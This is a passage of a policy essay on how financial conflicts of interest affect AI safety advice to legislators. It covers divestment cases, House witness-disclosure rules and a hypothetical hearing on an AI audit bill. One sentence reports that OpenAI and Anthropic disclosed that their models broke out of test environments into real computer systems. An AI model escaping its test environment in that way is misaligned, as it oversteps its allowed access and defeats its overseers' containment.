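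Reuters, in BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), judged the reaction broader than the response to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and noted that it included members who seldom take part in debates on AI. The shares Coxon gave up may not explain this, though he had given up more than most of the people who resigned before him. Some members had responded before Axios reported on the shares on Wednesday evening, and the members whom reporters quoted didn't mention them. Sanders stressed that "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger, an argument that applies equally to employees who kept their equity.

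Other events may have mattered more. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. On the Wednesday after Coxon's post, OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. Some of the legislative work also began before the resignation. Senator Ted Cruz said he was preparing a bill on catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while".

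Congressional leaders did not hurry. The House had four working days left before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow data centre bill. Many Democrats talked about AI regulation as a task for 2027.

A senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee, who asked Solender for anonymity, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who bring such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker discounted the warning because of its content, and would probably have discounted it just as much if Coxon had kept his shares or never owned any. The same lawmaker supported a select committee partly because it, rather than their own staff, could "do that work for me," so they would still be relying on someone else's judgment.

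### Officials with AI investments

Unlike Hendrycks and Coxon, who chose what to give up, government officials have to follow conflict-of-interest rules. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 while keeping a position at his firm, Craft Ventures. US criminal law bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their finances, but the official who appointed them can waive the ban after deciding that the financial interest is too small to be likely to affect their work.

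The White House granted Sacks two such waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. According to the first, Sacks and Craft Ventures had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency investments, about $85 million of which was attributable to Sacks. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that he still had 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. His filings did not give the value of his remaining stakes or the dates he had sold the others. A spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest and said he had followed the ethics rules.

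Sacks sold some assets, disclosed others and obtained waivers that let him work despite the rest. The White House published the waivers, so outsiders could dispute them, which they cannot do with the FDA's unpublished waivers. But without knowing what his stakes were worth, outsiders could not tell whether the waivers were reasonable. A policy that raised the value of AI companies by 10% would earn him about $45,000 if his 449 stakes were worth $1,000 each on average, and about $4.5 million if they were worth $100,000 each. Holding so many stakes, like holding a diversified fund, mainly gives the owner a reason to favour the industry as a whole.

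In June 2023, Ian Hogarth became chair of the British government's new taskforce on advanced AI models. He had invested in dozens of AI companies, and he agreed to sell some holdings and stay out of decisions that touched others. This combination suits an investor with many stakes, who can sell those in the companies the taskforce is most likely to affect and step aside when the others occasionally come up. Neither remedy affected his opinions, but the government knew them when it chose him, because two months earlier he had published a long essay in the Financial Times warning about the race to build what he called "God-like" AI.

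### Disclosure in policy papers and articles

Advisers also reach legislators in writing. The RAND paper by Gekker and colleagues is an unusually good example of disclosure because it lists the recommendations that could benefit Irregular. A legislator's staff can get a second opinion on those recommendations without having to distrust the rest of the paper.

Stephen Casper and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a paper on AI policy had left out five of its authors' affiliations. Authors often list their company ties on their own websites, but readers have to think to look there. Even when asked to search, most volunteers in the British study of health professionals found nothing usable.

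People who cite a newspaper or magazine article may not mention its author's financial interests. In 2024 Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune that SB 1047 would harm open-source AI. Members of Congress cited the article in a letter, and Nancy Pelosi cited it in a statement against the bill. Astral Codex Ten quotes a complaint that neither the magazine nor the politicians mentioned Li's AI start-up, worth over $1 billion, or one of its backers, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which was campaigning against the bill. On the day he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced a group of advisers on AI governance, listing Li first.

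Hendrycks and Li had each founded a company that might gain or lose from the bill, and each was advising people on how to vote. Hendrycks gave up his stake after an article about it, while Li seems to have kept her influence with the governor despite her company. The bill's critics complained about Hendrycks and its supporters about Li, though both advisers may have believed their own advice. It is less clear whether Li's company stood to gain or lose, because the bill covered only the largest models and might never have applied to it. Disclosure would have let readers consider that question.

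### What so few cases can show

| Person | Financial interest | Remedy | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | Stake in a testing company | Divested and became an unpaid adviser | Advisory roles, his group's donors, his convictions |
| Jacob Coxon | Unvested Anthropic shares, OpenAI shares | Left before the Anthropic shares vested | The OpenAI shares, plans to work on public warnings |
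| David Sacks | Hundreds of technology investments | Sold some and received waivers for the rest | At least 449 stakes with ties to AI |
| Ian Hogarth | Investments in dozens of AI companies | Agreed to sales and recusals | The holdings he kept, his published views |
| Fei-Fei Li | An AI start-up | None in the article | The start-up |

The table probably makes disclosure and divestment look less effective at calming critics than they are, because these people are not a fair sample of advisers with a conflict of interest. Their cases are well known because they were prominent and, usually, because somebody complained. An adviser who quietly sold some shares and satisfied everyone would not have made the news.

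Even without that problem, two divestments would be too few to estimate how often divesting satisfies critics. If it did so three times in four, there would still be a one in sixteen chance of it failing both times. The Hendrycks and Coxon cases show that divesting does not always satisfy critics, but not that it rarely does.

The cases provide even less evidence about bias. Hendrycks supported SB 1047 while he owned part of Gray Swan and did not change his position when he gave up the stake. One would expect this if the stake had never influenced him, but also if it had shaped his views while his group was helping to write the bill and he had kept those views. Determining which happened would require knowing what he would have advised if he had never owned the stake. Researchers could estimate how such interests affected stock analysts from the analysts' published recommendations, but nobody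 has a comparable record for advice on AI.

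## Rules for AI safety advice to legislators

Legislatures already have some rules about outside advice, most of which predate the AI industry. The best-known rule, in the US House of Representatives, requires witnesses to disclose government funding but little about any shares they own.

### What the US House asks witnesses

Anyone who testifies to a House committee in a nongovernmental capacity must file a "Truth in Testimony" statement with their written evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) lists what it must contain:

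- a curriculum vitae
- any federal grants or contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, that the witness or an organisation they represent received in the past 36 months and that relate to the hearing, with amounts and sources
- whether the witness is a fiduciary (for example a director, officer or adviser) of any organisation with an interest in the subject.

The committee must publish the statement 24 hours before the witness appears if it can, and at the latest one day afterwards.

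*Witness Disclosure Requirement* (Ramzanali, 2025) shows how little a disclosure form can reveal. Asad Ramzanali, a director of AI and technology policy, completed the seven-item form for the House Energy and Commerce Committee in June 2025. Ramzanali entered "self" as the entity represented and "N/A" for grants and foreign payments. The form has no question about shares, private donors or consulting fees from companies. The question about fiduciary roles takes only a yes or no, so a witness who ticks "yes" need not name the organisation or say how the bill would affect it.

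The gaps come from the rule's history. Representative John Doolittle, who proposed it, told Philanthropy Roundtable (*Truth in Testimony*) that it grew "without question" out of an effort to restrict lobbying by groups with government grants. The draft wording in the Heritage Foundation's *Truth in Testimony* therefore covered only federal grants and contracts. The House added foreign governments in 2015, after newspapers reported on their gifts to think tanks, and the fiduciary question in January 2021 (Responsible Statecraft, 2021).

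As a result, an engineer with $5 million of shares in an AI developer, but no seat on its board, can truthfully answer "no" to the form's fiduciary question, while a volunteer on the board of a small AI charity has to answer "yes".

### Loopholes and missing forms

Witnesses can also avoid reporting their employer's funding by testifying as individuals. In *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reports that, according to a House Rules Committee spokesman, witnesses need not disclose who funds their employer if a committee invites them in an individual capacity. Committees usually still introduce these witnesses by their think tank titles, so their testimony benefits from the think tank's prestige without disclosure of its donors.

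Witnesses also judge for themselves which payments relate to the hearing. At a May 2019 hearing on China's influence in Europe, three of the four witnesses came from think tanks that received money from European countries with an apparent interest in the subject. Only two disclosed the money, according to the Investigative Reporting Workshop.

POGO also looked for the forms that witnesses at three House committees should have filed between 2016 and 2018. About 10% of nongovernmental witnesses at Foreign Affairs and 26% at Appropriations had not filed one. At Armed Services, 77% had no form online, though the committee said it had received some forms without posting them. Compliance may have improved since then.

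POGO found no penalty for breaking the rule, apart from the chance that a member might criticize the witness on the House floor. Doolittle had wanted committees to strike the testimony of anyone who failed to disclose, but the House left that out. Withholding information from a committee is a federal crime, Responsible Statecraft notes, but the magazine later called a mention of the form in one expert's indictment "a rare reference". A 2021 proposal, which the House never adopted, would have barred witnesses who knowingly gave false answers, according to LegiList. It would also have made witnesses list their employer's foreign government donors even when they testified as individuals, according to Axios' *First look* (2021). The proposal would have narrowed the fiduciary question to organisations with certain foreign money, making the form even less useful for AI.

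A House committee can ask witnesses about their AI shares without action by the whole House. Committees can add requirements that don't contradict House rules, and two already have. The Natural Resources Committee asks about lawsuits involving the federal government, and the Foreign Affairs Committee asks about foreign contracts that a witness is still negotiating. A committee could also close the individual-capacity loophole through the wording of its invitations.

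### The Senate, California and Britain

The Senate requires less of witnesses than the House does. Its committees generally require written testimony at least a day before a hearing. But the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) describes no duty to disclose interests, and POGO found no Senate equivalent of the House form when it investigated. Most committees rarely put witnesses under oath at hearings on legislation.

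Two ordinary Senate practices could fill some of the gap. The *Standing Rules of the Senate* allow a committee to have its staff prepare a digest of the written testimony, and nothing prohibits the staff from adding each witness's interests. Most Senate committees need only one member present to take testimony, so the digest may be the main thing many senators see. Senators also often send witnesses written questions after a hearing, and could ask which parts of the bill would raise or lower the value of anything the witness owns.

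California's main disclosure law covers lobbying. It requires paid lobbyists to register and the organisations that employ them to report what they spend. A legislator can therefore find out who pays a lobbyist, but not whether an expert witness owns shares in an AI company.

British select committees don't treat all advisers the same way. A House of Commons committee can appoint specialist advisers to help with an inquiry, and it records their declared interests in its published minutes. Committee members must also declare their relevant interests. It makes sense to ask more of an adviser who helps a committee reach its conclusions than of a witness who speaks for an hour in public, because the adviser has more influence and uses it less publicly.

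### Scientific panels

Legislators can also rely on a panel that has already weighed the experts' claims. The European Union's AI Act creates a scientific panel to help enforce its rules on general-purpose models. Its members must publish a declaration of interests and be independent of every AI provider, which excludes developers' current staff and the knowledge they would bring. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, created in 2025, has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts. It can include developers' current staff, but no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

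In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that AI policy still lacks a body that establishes what researchers agree on, and takes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model. Governments and organisations nominate the IPCC's experts, and a bureau selects authors from a range of disciplines, regions and institutions. The authors work towards agreement by discussion instead of voting, and outside reviewers review several drafts. Where the authors can't agree, they describe the disagreement and express uncertainty in terms tied to fixed ranges of probability. The IPCC also publishes a detailed policy on conflicts of interest.

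This process would deal with some problems that disclosure cannot. One author's shares matter less when dozens of others must accept the wording, and a legislator who reads that experts disagree does not have to work out whose interests explain the disagreement. It would do less about interests that most of the authors share. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to run the process. Bommasani acknowledges that companies supply much of the conference's funding, many of its attendees and some of its leadership, but thinks it could handle this as it handles conflicts among its peer reviewers. That seems optimistic, because a conference can give a paper to a reviewer from another university, but it would be harder to find a large group of AI researchers whose field doesn't depend on industry money.

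### Pressure on the US testing center

An advisory body can lose its independence even if its members have no financial interests. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests advanced AI models for the US government. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

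The next month, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the story, the center had stopped publishing its research. It had hired and lost two directors since April, one within days, and had no permanent leader. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

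Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that AI companies dislike. Others argue that the center could gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. Neither view is evidence that anyone changed a result. But legislators can't judge what the center no longer publishes, and Congress had been asking about its silence since August.

Even if the staff sold every share they own, none of the four remedies would stop a superior from deciding what they publish or from dismissing their director. Other rules protect against this, such as a fixed term for the director, a budget that Congress sets for several years, and a legal duty to publish test results by a deadline. A legislature that wants a neutral body to check what witnesses say would need both kinds of rule.

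### Audits and easier share sales

Two events in 2026 have made advisers' interests larger and easier to measure. The first was an Illinois law, signed in July, that will require large AI developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law of its kind. If ten developers each paid $5 million for an annual audit, auditors would share $50 million a year, and a similar federal law could make the market permanent. People who know how to audit an AI developer will therefore often have a business interest in whether a legislature requires audits, who may perform them and how thorough they must be.

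The second was Anthropic's stock market listing in November. Anthropic let some staff sell shares before the usual wait of six months or so, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). On the first day of trading, current and former employees, consultants, officers and non-founder directors could sell up to 315 million shares in total. Restrictions on about 1.3 billion more shares end in four steps between December 15 and February 2. Another 1.7 billion shares are released shortly after the company reports its 2026 results, and more follow over the next year.

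An Anthropic employee who advises a legislature can therefore no longer say that employees can't sell their equity. Some still can't sell all of it, because part may be restricted or unvested.

A market price also makes disclosure more informative. Before Anthropic's listing, a legislator could only guess what an employee's shares were worth. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 two days later, so a holding of 10,000 shares fell in value from $1,115,000 to $883,000. Researchers can now measure how the price moves when a bill advances or fails, which would give some evidence on whether shareholders gain or lose from safety rules.

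### Legislators' own investments

Many of the legislators who receive the advice also have a financial stake in the AI industry. Moore (2026) found in *Here Are the Members of Congress Invested in the AI Industry* that at least 105 members of Congress, about one in five, report household investments in AI developers, chip makers, data centres and similar companies. The total is known only to be between $75 million and $287 million, because members report in broad ranges. Most of it is in large companies such as Nvidia, Meta and Alphabet. At least 44 of these members sit on committees that handle AI safety, consumer protection, semiconductors or trade with China.

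Disclosure depends on legislators using the information fairly, and a legislator who owns AI shares may not. A member with Nvidia shares may scrutinize the donors of a witness who wants limits on chips, but ignore the donors of a witness who opposes those limits. The disclosure would then give the member a respectable reason to dismiss unwelcome advice. Committee staff could reduce this risk by summarizing every witness's interests in the same format.

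### A hearing on an audit bill

Suppose a committee is considering a bill that would make each developer of the largest AI models pay for a yearly audit by an approved company. The disputed questions are which companies may do the audits and whether a failed audit should stop the developer from releasing a model. The committee invites four people, all fictional.

The first adviser works for a listed developer worth $1 trillion and owns $2 million of its shares. The second founded an audit company worth $10 million and owns 40% of it. The third directs a non-profit that gets 60% of its budget from one donor, who holds shares in the developer. The fourth is an academic who advises for free, but who invented the audit method that the bill would require and relies on free computing time from a developer.

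| Witness | What the House form would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's employee | The employer, on the CV | The $2 million of shares |
| Audit-company founder | "Yes" to the fiduciary question | The size of the stake and the customers the bill would bring |
| Non-profit director | "Yes" to the fiduciary question | The donor and the donor's shares |
| Unpaid academic | Any federal grants for research on audits | The free computing time and the academic's stake in the method |

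The employee's financial stake differs greatly from one part of the bill to another. If investors expected the audits to cost the developer $200 million over the years, or 0.02% of the company's value, the employee would lose about $400. If investors also thought that a failed audit might delay a major model, and the shares fell by 3%, the employee would lose $60,000. The employee has little reason to slant an answer about what audits cost, but a much stronger reason to argue that they should not block a release.

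The founder has a $4 million stake in the audit company and would gain another $4 million if the bill doubled the company's value, but only if the company qualified as an approved auditor. The founder's stake is only twice the size of the employee's, yet on these figures the bill could affect it far more.

### Testifying

All four should testify, because the committee needs what they know and they speak in public, where opponents can answer them. Disclosure is the appropriate remedy at this stage, and is meant to help members decide how much to rely on each statement. In the experiments, disclosure by itself did little to make advice less biased and could even make it worse.

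The disclosure needs to be more specific than the House form. The founder should report a 40% stake worth about $4 million and name the sections that would bring the company customers and any that would hurt it, as the RAND paper on AI security did when it listed recommendations that could benefit its authors' company. The non-profit director should name each donor who provides a large part of the budget and say whether that donor holds AI shares. The academic should mention the computing time and the method. Staff should then put all four disclosures in the memo that members receive before the hearing, because people feel less pressure to follow bad advice when a third party reports the interest.

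The committee should require the same disclosures from all four, to avoid the kind of bias that one-sided disclosure caused in the mortgage experiment.

Staff also need instructions for using the information, such as getting a second opinion on any claim that favours the witness's interest. If the founder says that only companies with three years' experience can audit safely, and few companies besides the founder's have that much, staff should ask someone outside the audit business whether that is true.

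If the founder says an audit will take six weeks and cost $2 million, staff can also record the estimate and compare it with the first Illinois audits.

The committee loses little expertise by requiring disclosure at this stage. Witnesses spend an hour or two on paperwork, and a few may refuse to reveal what they own. The committee could reduce refusals by accepting ranges instead of exact values, as Congress does for its members.

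Opponents of strict rules have good reasons to want the questions limited to large interests that bear on the bill. Disclosure might lead members to reject sound advice from the founder, as some clients did in the experiments. Small non-profits have no compliance staff, and some donors to unpopular causes have honest reasons for wanting privacy. But these reasons don't justify keeping members ignorant of a $4 million stake, and the second opinion gives members a way to judge the founder's advice on its merits.

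### Drafting

Advisers who help draft a bill should recuse themselves from clauses that affect their financial interests. Members can compare a founder's testimony with that of other witnesses, but a finished draft gives them only one definition of "qualified auditor", and they may not know what the alternatives were. Disclosure is a weak protection here because members still can't see how the definition would otherwise have read. Late divestment, as in Hendrycks's case, leaves the wording in place.

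Under this approach, the founder would not advise on the clause about who may audit, the employee would not advise on the clause about blocking releases, and the academic would not advise on the choice of method. Each could still help with the rest of the bill. The founder probably knows best how long an auditor needs inside a company, but a longer audit means a larger fee, so staff should also ask the employee and the academic.

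It is harder to choose a rule for the non-profit director. The donor's shares could make the donor wary of the whole bill, while the non-profit's mission is a reason to support it, so there is no single clause for the director to avoid. Balancing the director's advice suits this case better than recusal, and the committee could do that by having a second reader with different funding review anything the director drafts.

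Nobody has tested clause-by-clause recusal in a legislature. The case for it rests on the weakness of the alternatives and on evidence from other settings that people interpret facts in their own favour without noticing.

The committee loses more expertise under this rule than it does at the hearing, mostly because the developer's employee can't help write the clause. Only the developer's staff may know how it tests a model before release, and a clause written without them could require something impossible. The committee can keep most of that knowledge by asking the employee for facts but not for wording. Committee staff send the employee written questions, publish the answers, write the clause themselves, and then invite all four witnesses to comment on it in public.

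An opponent would object, largely correctly, that few committees have staff who can do this and that companies will send their preferred wording to friendly members anyway. The US Constitution protects the right to petition the government, so a committee can't stop the founder from mailing in a definition of "auditor". But it can decide who works on its own draft and publish the outside texts it used, with the senders' names. If a committee has nobody able to write the clause, it should hire someone before it adopts a strict rule, because a badly written clause could do more damage than a slightly biased one.

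### Deciding

Suppose the bill passes and creates a five-member board to approve auditors and set audit standards. The board's decisions could make or ruin a company and would often be close, so the evidence supports removing members' financial interests before they start.

Recusal works when a decision concerns one company. A board member with shares in a developer could leave the room when the board discusses that developer's audit. Recusal works badly for general standards, because they affect every developer. A member who stepped aside from those decisions would have little left to do, but staying would mean setting rules for their own investment. The remedy for a post that involves setting general standards is to sell the shares or not take the job.

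The founder could not sensibly join the board without giving up both the stake and the role at the company. The employee would have to leave the developer, forgo unvested shares and sell the rest. If a lock-up prevents the employee from selling some of the shares until a year after the listing, the employee should not vote on general standards until then. The non-profit director has nothing to sell, but would need to leave the donor-funded job or find a different funder.

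When several capable people are available, the legislature should choose those who never held a stake, because an employee who sells a stake might keep some of the old bias, as longer-serving stock analysts did after the 2003 settlement.

Working for free doesn't qualify anyone, even if the academic looks like the obvious choice. The academic should give up the free computing time and leave decisions about their own method to the others. The board should also pay its members a proper salary to replace some of the income it asks them to give up.

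The board loses the most expertise at this stage, because the rule would exclude the founder and probably the employee, who may understand audits better than anyone who remains. Average expertise on the FDA's committees fell sharply after a similar exclusion. The board can recover some of that expertise by calling both people as witnesses. If it can't find an independent specialist, it can grant a waiver for a small holding and publish the reasons, unlike the FDA, which keeps some of its waivers unpublished.

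A serious argument against strict rules is that no study shows AI experts with shares make worse decisions than those without, and that an independent board that misunderstands the technology could approve worthless audits. This argument would be decisive if the choice were between one conflicted expert and several ignorant outsiders, but it is weaker when the board can question the expert in public and then decide without the expert. It is stronger when the job requires rarer technical skills, so a legislature might reasonably accept more waivers for a board that reviews test methods than for one that only chooses among auditors.

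The opponent could also ask why advisers should have to sell their shares when legislators don't. Members of Congress vote first on the audit bill, and at least 44 of those on relevant committees have AI investments in their households. Recusal would deprive a member's district or state of that member's vote, but a member who sold the shares could keep voting.
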